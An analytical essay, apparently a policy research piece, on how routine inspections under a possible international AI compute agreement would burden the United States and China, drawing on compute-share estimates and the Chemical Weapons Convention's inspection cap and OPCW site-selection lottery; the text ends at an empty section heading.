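# How inspections under an AI agreement would fall on the United States and China

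## What an inspection burden is and where frontier computing sits

States that sign an arms control agreement usually want a way to check on each other, and the most intrusive is an inspection. People sent by an international body or another state enter a site and compare what they find with what the government declared. Researchers have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence that would also rely on inspections, for example to enforce a limit on the size of the models companies may train. No such agreement is in force. If states concluded one, its inspectors would have to go where the computing power is, and most of it is in two rival countries, the United States and, a long way behind, China.

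Developers train and run the most capable AI models on huge numbers of specialised chips. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a small city. "Compute" means computing power, and "frontier compute" means the large clusters of chips used to train and run the most capable models.

### Why an agreement would need visits

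Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre without entering it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds sites through company announcements, news reports and social media posts. It then estimates each site's power capacity and compute from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. These estimates show a site's size but not what its chips are doing, and in satellite images a data centre used to train a model above an agreed limit looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

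An inspector on site could compare the number of chips with the owner's declaration, look at records of large computing jobs, and check that nobody has tampered with monitoring equipment left on an earlier visit. Technology might take over part of this work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes location verification, a family of methods that US policymakers are considering for finding out where exported chips are. But a chip's location does not show what it computes, so I expect these tools would make visits less frequent but probably not replace them.

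Most visits under an AI agreement would probably be routine inspections, which are made to declared sites without any accusation against the state. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, which opens civilian chemical plants to international inspectors and spreads their visits over dozens of countries. A challenge inspection, by contrast, is a short-notice visit that one state demands because it suspects another of a violation. Routine inspections matter more in determining who bears the burden, because they happen every year and a rule written in advance decides where they go.

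### Measuring the burden

Inspection burden is the demands and risks that inspections impose on the inspected side. It can be measured by the number of visits a state receives, the share of its sites that inspectors visit, the inspector-days (inspectors multiplied by days on site), the money and staff time that hosts spend, or the secrets that visitors might carry away. A state's burden can be high by one measure and low by another.

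In a hypothetical example, country A declares 40 data centres and country B declares 4. In one year, inspectors visit ten of A's sites, with a team of four staying two days at each. They visit three of B's sites, but these are bigger, and a team of six stays five days at each. Every day of a visit costs the host country $50,000 in escorts, staff time and interrupted work.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Heavier burden |
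|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the year | 10 | 3 | A |
| Share of sites visited | 25% | 75% | B |
| Inspector-days | 80 | 90 | B |
| Total cost to hosts | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | A |
| Cost per declared site | $25,000 | $187,500 | B |

A's diplomats can accurately complain that their country receives more than three times as many visits as B. B's diplomats can reply, also accurately, that inspectors see most of what B owns but only a quarter of what A owns. Any argument about a fair distribution therefore starts with a choice between counting visits and measuring the share inspected. A would obviously favour the first and B the second.

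The table leaves out the exposure of secrets because nobody has a good unit for it. One visit to a hall where a company is training an unreleased model could do that company more harm than twenty visits to halls full of older chips. Managed access is the set of rules that let a host cover or switch off sensitive things while still showing inspectors what they need. It reduces this harm, but by how much is hard to know beforehand. Exposure of secrets may well be the largest burden for AI firms, which is a reason to be careful with any comparison that only counts visits.

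### Where the computing power is

According to the newest estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dated 27 October 2026, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which work unusually well here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

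China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, as 何 also reports, but a smaller share of their total performance because it relies on weaker chips, partly due to US export controls. An agreement that set its inspection threshold by chip count would therefore cover relatively more of China's chips than one that set it by performance.

A widely cited older estimate from Epoch AI, as of May 2025, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip) in the United States and 15% in China. That estimate covers clusters that researchers had identified, whereas the 2026 estimate adds up chips as they arrived over almost five years, so the two don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. The American share is close to three-quarters in both.

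No other country or bloc has nearly as much AI computing power as the United States or China. The European Union has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one campus that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

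Inspectors visit buildings, though, and counting buildings gives yet another split. In July 2026, Epoch AI's list of very large AI data centres, in operation or under construction, had more than 60 entries. Three of them, or about 5%, were in China, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. The Chinese sites may also be fairly small. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

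### How far to trust the numbers

The site lists are incomplete. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its data centre list covered 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites, and a later total is 99 sites. Its separate cluster database, the source of the May 2025 shares, covers only 10% to 20% of global performance, according to an Epoch caveat reported by Tech Jack Solutions. Epoch finds sites largely through public announcements, so a country whose companies announce less will have fewer sites on the list. For this reason, staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. They also left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

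Smuggling makes China's total even harder to estimate. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Other estimates fall inside that range. Tavenner cites one that more than 450,000 advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) measures in electrical power instead and finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

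If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of the total, China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, so China's share comes to about 10%, in line with the customs figure. The low smuggling estimate reduces that share to about 8%, and the high one raises it to about 15%. Even at 15%, the United States has roughly five times as much compute as China. The uncertainty is large for anyone trying to verify China's declarations, since up to half of the compute to be declared might have entered the country illegally, but the United States would still receive most of the inspectors.

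A bigger problem is that all these shares describe AI compute in general, much of which has nothing to do with the frontier. The five developers with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that together they used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest runs things like social media recommendation systems, smaller language models, and models for biology or robotics. Because all five developers are American, an agreement confined to the best-equipped developers might fall even more heavily on the United States than 72% suggests, but I have seen no comparable breakdown for Chinese developers to confirm this. The frontier portion is also growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the world total triples,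 they will reach 40% in about two and a half years.

### The site's location and the owner's nationality

A data centre can involve three countries: the one where it stands, the home country of the company that owns the chips, and the home country of the company that uses them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much the first two can differ across the AI industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam are linked to one position, while Vietnam hosts four. The report adds that neither location nor headquarters alone puts a government in control.

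A plant's location normally determines which state must accept its inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) obliges each member to open the relevant plants on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control, and nuclear safeguards use similar terms. A foreign-owned plant counts toward the state it stands in because only that state can issue visas to inspectors and compel the owner to admit them. An exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which Soviet inspectors visited American bases in Western Europe, though the host governments had to agree first.

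Ownership of AI chips is even more lopsided than their location suggests. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is almost the same as the American share by location, but it covers a different set of chips, because it includes those the five own abroad and excludes those in the United States that belong to anyone else. Neither ownership nor location determines who uses a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many clusters remotely.

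The Emirati company G42 is to build and operate a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with several American firms. Under a territorial rule, the United Arab Emirates would admit the inspectors and the visits would be counted as its burden, but the secrets at risk would be largely American. Counting visits would not capture that risk at all.

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which US export controls generally permit, according to Epoch AI. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Roughly 2 million were inside China at the end of 2025, so inspections on Chinese soil would miss a lot of Chinese AI work. Drafters could extend the duty to whatever a state's companies own or rent elsewhere, but inspectors would still need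 the host country's consent.

### What could change the split

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so about 70% of the capacity at the end of a typical year is less than a year old. A country that built unusually fast for two years could noticeably change each country's share of the total.

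The Gulf is the most likely place for this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, and they find that speed is the strongest influence on where companies build. Their estimates exclude delays from the war in Iran, and a delay of a year and a half would move the UAE from first to fourth in their ranking of ten countries. There are also plans for a gigawatt or more in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India, but I would not put much weight on them yet. South Korea's three-gigawatt project is one of the largest planned, but the Carnegie study found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in the country. More than a year after the EU announced its programme for large "gigafactories", no construction had begun. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that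 Europe will triple its share to 15% by 2031, but only in a scenario where European governments change course in 2026.

Chinese chipmakers remain far behind Nvidia. Chinese-made chips held more than half of China's own AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. American companies also plan to spend more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the four main American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, compared with $53 billion over three years for Alibaba, one of China's largest AI firms.

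Policy decisions in Washington and Beijing could change China's share of compute faster than building chip factories could. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, describes the US as still undecided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls. According to a Reuters report cited in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in late 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile equals nearly a third of all the compute China had at the end of 2025.

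## How the Chemical Weapons Convention shares out and caps inspections

An AI agreement would need a rule for dividing inspections between states with very unequal numbers of sites, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides an example. Most of its industrial inspections are of fairly ordinary chemical plants, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, even if it has over a thousand of these plants. Within that limit, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, chooses sites through a weighted lottery. Because of both the limit and the lottery, inspectors see a smaller share of the plants in states that have more of them.

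### Which plants fall under the cap

The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a student conference, defines Schedule 1 chemicals as toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial use but could also be used as weapons or to make them. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and plastics manufacturers use today.

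The largest class of plants is the "other chemical production facility", or OCPF, a plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that appear on no schedule. States must also declare a site where a single plant makes more than 30 tonnes of an unscheduled compound containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that occur in many nerve and blister agents. Inspectors may visit such a plant only if it makes more than 200 tonnes. OCPFs matter because some have equipment that a government could switch to making weapons.

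Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, a state's combined inspections at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs may not exceed three plus 5% of the sites it declares in these two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. No site may receive more than two inspections a year under the rules for either class. These limits apply only to routine inspections, not to challenge inspections.

Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections fall outside the cap. Each Schedule 2 site can be inspected at most twice a year, but there is no limit on the total number of Schedule 2 inspections in a state. The OPCW decides how often to inspect a site based on how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores, and how easily its owner could convert it. The treaty tells the OPCW to consider "equitable geographical distribution" only when it chooses Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, where the chemicals are less dangerous.

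In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections. The table uses the figures in its annual report, OPCW (2025).

| Class of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per inspection | Under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 | No |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 | No |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 | Yes |
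| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 | Yes |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 | |

The two capped classes received 74% of the visits but only 56% of the inspector-days, because their inspections are short. A Schedule 3 inspection may last up to 24 hours, with five days' notice, while a Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours, with two days' notice. So a state at its limit of 20 receives many visits, but each is comparatively light.

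The OPCW has also reduced inspections in the two capped classes, Schedule 3 and OCPFs. It carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) breaks down the 2015 budget into 11 Schedule 1, 42 Schedule 2, 19 Schedule 3 and 169 OCPF inspections. The Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 figures were the same in 2024, so the whole reduction of 41 inspections between those years came from the capped classes. The pandemic cut the total to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it recovered to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. The total for 2026 may well be lower again, since unpaid American dues left the OPCW short of a quarter of its budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

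### The arithmetic of the cap

For a state that declares *n* sites in the two capped classes, the yearly maximum is 3 + 0.05*n* inspections or 20, whichever is smaller. The maximum rises by one inspection for every 20 additional sites until it reaches 20 at 340 sites.

| Declared sites | 3 + 5% of sites | Per-state cap | Largest share visited in a year | Years to visit every site once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
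| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 |
| 1,400 | 73 | 20 | 1.4% | 70 |

Between 20 and 340 sites, the share falls because the flat allowance of three inspections adds a lot to it for a state with a small industry but very little for one with hundreds of plants. Above 340 sites, the share falls because of the ceiling of 20 inspections. Without the ceiling, it would level off just above 5%, and a state with 1,400 sites would have to accept up to 73 inspections. The ceiling cuts that state's share to 1.4%.

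The maximum burden on a state with 1,400 sites is five times that on a state with 20 sites when counted in visits, but only a fourteenth as large when measured by the share of sites visited.

Most states receive fewer inspections than their cap allows. Eighty states have declared about 5,000 sites in the two classes. If every state received its maximum, the total could be as many as 490 inspections a year, before applying the ceiling of 20. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 147. Its budget determines how many capped inspections take place worldwide, and the cap matters only in the few states where the lottery would otherwise lead to more inspections than the treaty allows.

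### How the OPCW picks the sites

The treaty requires the OPCW to choose sites at random, with the selection weighted by geographical distribution and by what the OPCW knows about each site, but it doesn't specify the method. The current method dates from 2012, and the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes it in full for OCPFs.

The OPCW begins by giving every OCPF a relevance score, known as A15, which estimates how useful the site would be to somebody who wanted to make chemical weapons:

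A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants on the site that make the relevant organic chemicals. M is 3 for sites that make between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 for sites that make less or more. The largest plants probably get the lower value because they tend to make one bulk product and would be hard to convert. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product, with 7 for groups such as pesticides and pharmaceuticals. P is 7 if at least one plant makes a compound containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A is 1 if the site has not been inspected in the past ten years, and otherwise the number of years since its last inspection divided by ten.

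Because the formula multiplies its factors, scores vary widely. A pesticide site with four plants, one of which makes a phosphorus compound, and an output of 5,000 tonnes scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176 if it has never been inspected. A site with one plant making 50,000 tonnes of a product in the lowest group scores 1. If inspectors had visited the pesticide site two years earlier, the last factor, A, would be 0.2 instead of 1, and the site's score would fall to 235.

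Next, the OPCW sorts the sites into four worldwide pools. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D. The OPCW ranks the rest by score within each country, then puts each country's top third into pool A, its middle third into pool B and its bottom third into pool C. Repeat visits to pool D take up part of each year's inspections (5% up to 2011, and 20% in 2015). Of the remaining inspections, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. When repeat visits make up 20%, about 68% of all OCPF inspections go to pool A.

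Ranking sites within each country puts the top third of each country's sites in pool A, and these may differ a lot from the top third worldwide. A fairly worrying plant can end up in pool B because its country has many worrying plants, while a plant of little concern can be in pool A because the others in its country are of even less concern.

The OPCW holds a separate draw for each pool. Every state receives geographical points equal to one plus half the square root of the number of sites it has in the pool. It also receives technical points equal to one plus half the square root of the sum of those sites' A15 scores. The OPCW converts each set of points into a share of the worldwide total, and the average of a state's two shares is its chance of receiving any given inspection from that pool.

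Suppose a pool contains sites from just three countries, one large, one medium and one small. Scores average 25 for sites in the large and medium countries and 100 for sites in the small country.

| | Large country | Medium country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in the pool | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Share of all sites | 79.4% | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| Geographical points | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum of A15 scores | 10,000 | 2,500 | 400 |
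| Technical points | 51 | 26 | 11 |
| Chance of receiving each inspection | 57.9% | 30.6% | 11.5% |
| Average chance per site, if the pool has ten inspections | 1.4% | 3.1% | 29% |

The large country has 100 times as many sites as the small one but only five times as great a chance of receiving an inspection, so each plant in the small country is about 20 times as likely to be inspected. The technical points change this little because they also depend on a square root. The small country's plants are four times as relevant as everyone else's, but this raises its share only from 10.5% on geographical points to 12.5% on technical ones.

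Finally, the method divides half of each state's chance of selection equally among its sites and the other half in proportion to their A15 scores. The OPCW checks the results against the treaty's limits, and once a state reaches its cap, its remaining selections go to other states.

### From equal odds to a square root

Inspectors have visited OCPFs since 2000, and for the first several years the lottery gave plants in states with big industries a much lower chance of inspection. Gulay and Forman describe a two-step procedure in which the OPCW first drew a state, with equal odds for each, and then drew a plant within it. With the 137 OCPF inspections and 80 states of 2024, equal odds would give each state an average of 1.7 visits a year. Inspectors would visit about one in 800 plants a year in a state with 1,400 of them, but would visit a state's only plant almost twice a year.

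In 2007 the OPCW's Director-General introduced a one-step method, used from 2008, in which the number and relevance of a state's plants both affect its chances of being inspected. The geographical and technical points date from this version. The 2011 revision added the pools and updated the product weights, after member states asked for more inspections at the most relevant plants. It was designed to preserve the distribution of inspections between states, and the OPCW told members that the geographical distribution would remain "essentially the same".

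The director-general adopted both versions as interim measures because the treaty calls for a third factor, proposals from member states about which sites to inspect, and members have never agreed on a basis for these proposals. The OPCW still described its method as interim in 2023, sixteen years after the first version. Negotiators of a new agreement might be somewhat encouraged that the lottery has worked without a final settlement. But the treaty fixed the cap in 1993 and left the harder question of where inspectors should go to later talks, which then stalled.

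Member states agreed on some guidelines in October 2011. According to Gulay and Forman, sites that have never been inspected should take priority, and no state with inspectable sites should go more than about eight years without an inspection. Each year at least 50% of these states, and if possible 60%, should receive at least one industry inspection of any kind. The last guideline makes the first harder to follow, because it spreads inspections across many countries, most of which have few plants, while the unvisited plants are mostly in a few countries.

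### Where the inspections went

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives the most detailed recent figures, which are for 2022. That year 79 states had sites open to inspection, and 42 of them, or 53%, were due to receive at least one visit. This met the minimum guideline but fell short of the preferred 60%. In 2019 the figure was 41 of 79 states.

These figures come from a plan for 162 OCPF inspections in 2022, although the OPCW had money for only 110. It used 162, the number budgeted for the previous year, because it thought 110 would not represent the method fairly. Fewer inspections would normally reach fewer states, and if just three of the 42 had dropped out, the real share would have been below 50%. The 2019 figures are better evidence on this point because they describe inspections that took place.

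The 2022 plan distributed inspections somewhat unevenly by region. States in the Asian Group, one of the OPCW's five regional groups, had 59% of the inspectable OCPFs and were due to receive 51% of the inspections. That is about 83 of the 162 planned inspections, compared with about 96 under a proportional split. The Western group had 31% of sites and 32% of inspections. Most of the difference went to Eastern Europe, with 4% of sites and 8% of inspections, and to Latin America and the Caribbean, with 5% and 8%.

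Regional totals hide some large differences between individual states, which arise mostly from chance in the lottery. In 2022, states with between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive anywhere from two to nine inspections.

The OPCW also had to change the plan where the lottery selected more sites in a state than the treaty's cap allowed. It moved the surplus inspections to other states, following the order of the draw. The OPCW reports a correlation of 0.98 between a state's number of sites and the number the lottery selected, where 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. After it applied the cap, the correlation between the number of sites and planned inspections was 0.89.

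The correlation was lower still in the plans for 2020 (0.78) and 2021 (0.79). It is a crude measure, though, because most of the 79 states have only a handful of sites and a state with over a thousand can strongly affect the result. The drop from 0.98 to 0.89 could reflect a change in just one or two countries. The OPCW does not report how many inspections it moved or which states were at their limit. Small states can reach their limit too, since one with five declared sites may receive no more than three inspections.

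The figures show that the cap redistributes inspections without reducing the total. When one state reaches its limit, the OPCW still carries out the budgeted number of inspections, and states below their limits receive the difference. A cap that protects the states with the largest industries therefore slightly increases the burden on the others. With 80 inspected states, this is easy to overlook because each receives at most a few of the displaced inspections.

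### The supply of unvisited plants

In 2011 the OPCW did not expect the ceiling of 20 to matter much. It projected that no state would receive more than 16 of the 127 OCPF inspections budgeted for that year. By 2019, when the OPCW carried out 169, some states had reached their limits and it had moved their surplus inspections elsewhere, according to its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020). The larger budget explains part of the change, since 16 inspections out of 127 would become about 21 out of 169.

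Another part of the explanation is probably that small states are running out of plants that inspectors have never seen. The method sends most inspections to unvisited sites, and a country with ten plants has none left after a few years. In 2022 more than half of the 79 states had no site in pool A, while four states had between 50 and 350 each. According to the OPCW, three-quarters of states had almost no unvisited sites left, another 15 would soon be in the same position, and four or five would still have a large number. As small states drop out of pools A, B and C, the lottery can select only sites in large states, where the cap limits the number of inspections.

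If only five states have unvisited OCPFs, and none may receive more than 20 inspections a year, at most 100 inspections a year can go to new sites. At the 2024 level of 137 inspections, at least 37 would have to be repeat visits, and more if some of the five declared fewer than 340 sites, which would lower their cap. Those repeat visits would go disproportionately to small states whose plants inspectors already know.

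Some governments objected to frequent return visits at the same plants, and in 2019 the OPCW changed its method for selecting sites so that a recently inspected site was less likely to come up again. The changes also raised the number of states due to receive OCPF inspections, which had been falling for several years, from 37 in 2019 to 46 in the plan for 2020. The OPCW warned that the improvement was unlikely to last, and the number had fallen to 41 in the plan for 2022. Members discussed how the method was performing again in 2024.

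### Why 20?

The treaty gives no reason for setting the ceiling at 20, and there is no clear mathematical reason for it. A ceiling of 15 would have started to limit inspections at 240 sites, and one of 25 at 440. It looks like a round number that came out of bargaining.

The ceiling of 20 inspections a year can benefit only the few countries whose chemical industries are large enough to have more than 340 sites. Before ratifying, their governments can tell chemical companies that there will never be more than 20 of these visits a year, whatever happens to the size of the industry or to the OPCW's budget. The flat allowance of three permits more inspections in countries with few sites. Without it, a country with 20 sites would have at most one visit a year, and a country with ten would have none in most years.

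Cost may have been another reason for the cap. Inspections of ordinary plants were the most speculative part of the regime, since nobody knew how many such plants there were or how often inspectors would find anything. A ceiling limited what members could be asked to pay for. But cost better explains a cap on the worldwide total than a cap for each state, and members already control the worldwide total through the annual budget.

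### What the cap costs in detection

Suppose one plant in a country is breaking the rules. If inspectors visit as many sites as the cap allows and every site is equally likely to be chosen each year, the chance that they visit the plant at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^10, where *k* is the number of visits a year and *n* is the number of sites. The chance is 89% in a country with 20 sites, 57% with 100, 45% with 340 and 13% with 1,400. Without the ceiling, the country with 1,400 sites could receive 73 inspections a year, and the chance would rise to 41%.

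The comparison with 73 inspections exaggerates the ceiling's practical effect, because the OPCW could not afford that many in one country. They would use up half of the 147 capped inspections it carried out in 2024. If it had divided those 147 in strict proportion to declared sites, a country with 1,400 of the world's roughly 5,000 sites would have received about 41. At that rate, each plant would have a 26% chance of being visited over ten years. At recent budgets, then, the ceiling roughly halves the chance for a plant in a very large industry. Without the ceiling, a bigger budget could raise that chance from 26% to 41%. Most of the remaining gap to the 89% chance in a country with 20 sites comes from the flat allowance of three inspections.

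Targeting partly offsets this for the most relevant sites. In the 2022 plan, sites with an A15 score of 100 or more were 22% of the total but were due to get 40% of the inspections, so a highly relevant site was about 1.8 times as likely as the average site to be inspected. If the same ratio held inside the country with 1,400 sites, such a site's chance of being inspected within ten years would rise from 13% to about 23%.

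The targeting is weaker than its designers intended, however. Nearly all of it comes from the fixed split between the pools, and the score makes little difference within a pool. Sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of pool A in 2022 but received 25% of the pool's planned inspections, although the score is meant to favour more relevant sites. This is probably because the square-root formula gives each site in a small country a high chance of inspection, and the top third of a small country's industry often includes plants that would rank low elsewhere. In its 2020 report, the OPCW recommended improving the calculation to favour the most relevant plants within each pool. Some of the regime's loss of detection therefore comes from its lottery and would remain if members abolished the cap.

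A visit is also far from certain to detect a violation. Inspectors at a Schedule 3 site have a day to check that activities match the declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. None of the 200 left a formal "uncertainty" on the record, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. The most common result was a request for more information in the declarations, which the OPCW made after 108 inspections. Three of the visits to OCPFs were to plants that were too small or otherwise not subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations.

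A clean record is hard to interpret, because it would look the same whether inspections deterred cheating or nobody wanted to cheat at a declared plant. Deterrence depends on the odds of inspection, which an official who wanted to misuse a plant could estimate because the formula is public. In a country with well over 340 sites, the number of inspections stays at 20 as the industry grows, so each new plant slightly lowers the odds of a visit to every other plant.

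The convention can tolerate this partly because the cap does not apply to the most sensitive plants, those covered by Schedules 1 and 2. Inspectors visited 39% of Schedule 1 facilities and 18% of inspectable Schedule 2 sites in 2024. A country with a very large chemical industry receives these inspections on top of its 20, with no limit on how many sites the OPCW may choose. The cap therefore reduces detection most at plants whose equipment would have to be converted before a violation could occur. Challenge inspections are the remaining safeguard for those plants, but they depend on one government being willing to accuse another, and no government requested one in 2024.

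## China and the United States as inspected chemical producers

The ceiling of 20 inspections a year matters only to states with very large chemical industries, and China has the largest. By its own count China has hosted more OPCW inspections than any other country, and since at least 2008 it has complained about how the OPCW distributes them. Most of the debate in the United States came before it joined the convention, and it then wrote limits on inspectors into American law. Under an AI agreement, both governments would again have to let foreign officials into commercial sites full of trade secrets.

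### China's record as a host

China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025). It was the first state to pass 500 industrial inspections. Most of the other 193 probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War and that Japan must now destroy. The OPCW made 14 such visits in 2025, according to its *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). China wants the OPCW to monitor that work more closely, so these visits should hardly count as a burden on China.

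In March 2026, the head of China's delegation reported a newer total of more than 540 industry inspections in China, none of which had left an issue outstanding (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). A clean record is normal for OPCW industry inspections. The new total implies at least 33 inspections in a little over 14 months. Over the same months, the OPCW carried out 245 industry inspections worldwide, 200 in 2025 and 45 in early 2026, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

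| Period | Industry inspections in China | Industry inspections worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28 | 241 | 12% |
| 2018 to 2022 | 75 | 804 | 9% |
| January 2025 to early March 2026 | at least 33 | 245 | at least 13% |

The low share in the middle row probably reflects the pandemic. If 2018 and 2019 resembled 2016, those two years account for 56 of the 75 inspections, leaving 19 for 2020 to 2022. China was by then making exceptions to its usual rules to help the OPCW clear a backlog. China (2023) listed some of them in its position paper on industry verification: it received inspections in two consecutive weeks, opened five temporary points of entry, and admitted teams during official holidays.

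The latest row suggests that China now receives about 28 industry inspections a year, the same as in 2016. Its share has risen because the OPCW carries out fewer inspections elsewhere.

In 2016 China appears to have reached the per-state cap of 20 inspections exactly. It received 7 at Schedule 3 sites and 13 at OCPFs, as well as 8 at Schedule 2 sites, which don't count towards the cap. The total of 20 could be a coincidence, but the OCPF figure makes that less likely. The OPCW's 2011 projection implied that the state with the most OCPFs would receive about 21 of the 169 OCPF inspections then budgeted. China received only 13, as one would expect if its 7 Schedule 3 inspections had already counted towards the cap.

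The cap covered most of China's visits that year but only slightly more than half of the work. At 2024 average lengths for each type of inspection, the 20 capped visits would have taken about 174 inspector-days and the 8 uncapped Schedule 2 visits about 144. A Chinese official worried about future inspections would therefore watch the Schedule 2 visits.

### Visits per declared site

China says it has declared more industrial facilities than any other member. Neither its position papers nor its white paper gives the number, but two pieces of evidence narrow it down.

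Only a state with at least 340 sites may receive 20 capped inspections, so China must have had at least that many in 2016.

In the OPCW's lottery figures for 2022, the state with the most sites in pool A had about 350. Pool A holds the top third of a country's unvisited "other chemical production facilities" (OPCFs), so that state had roughly 1,050 plants that no inspector had ever entered. It was probably China, which claims to have the most facilities.

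China has grounds to complain of too many inspections only if its share of inspections exceeds its share of the world's sites. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 147 capped inspections, and there were 4,815 sites worldwide. If China received 20 of those inspections, its share was 13.6%, which would exceed its share of sites only if it had fewer than about 655. If it had 1,050 sites, inspectors visited 1.9% of them, compared with 3.4% of sites in the rest of the world.

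This estimate counts only unvisited OCPFs and leaves out the Chinese plants that inspectors have already seen, so the true Chinese percentage is probably lower still. The total number of Schedule 2 sites cannot be estimated in a similar way. China received 8 Schedule 2 inspections in 2016, or 19% of the world total if the OPCW carried out the 42 it had budgeted for in 2015. Whether that is a heavy share depends on how many Schedule 2 sites China had.

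China's position is stronger when judged by how many countries receive inspections. The 200 industry inspections of 2025 took place in 39 states. About 80 states have sites open to inspection, so roughly 49% were inspected, just short of the 50% guideline. Those 39 states averaged about five inspections each, while China received 28, more than five times the average.

### What China has asked for

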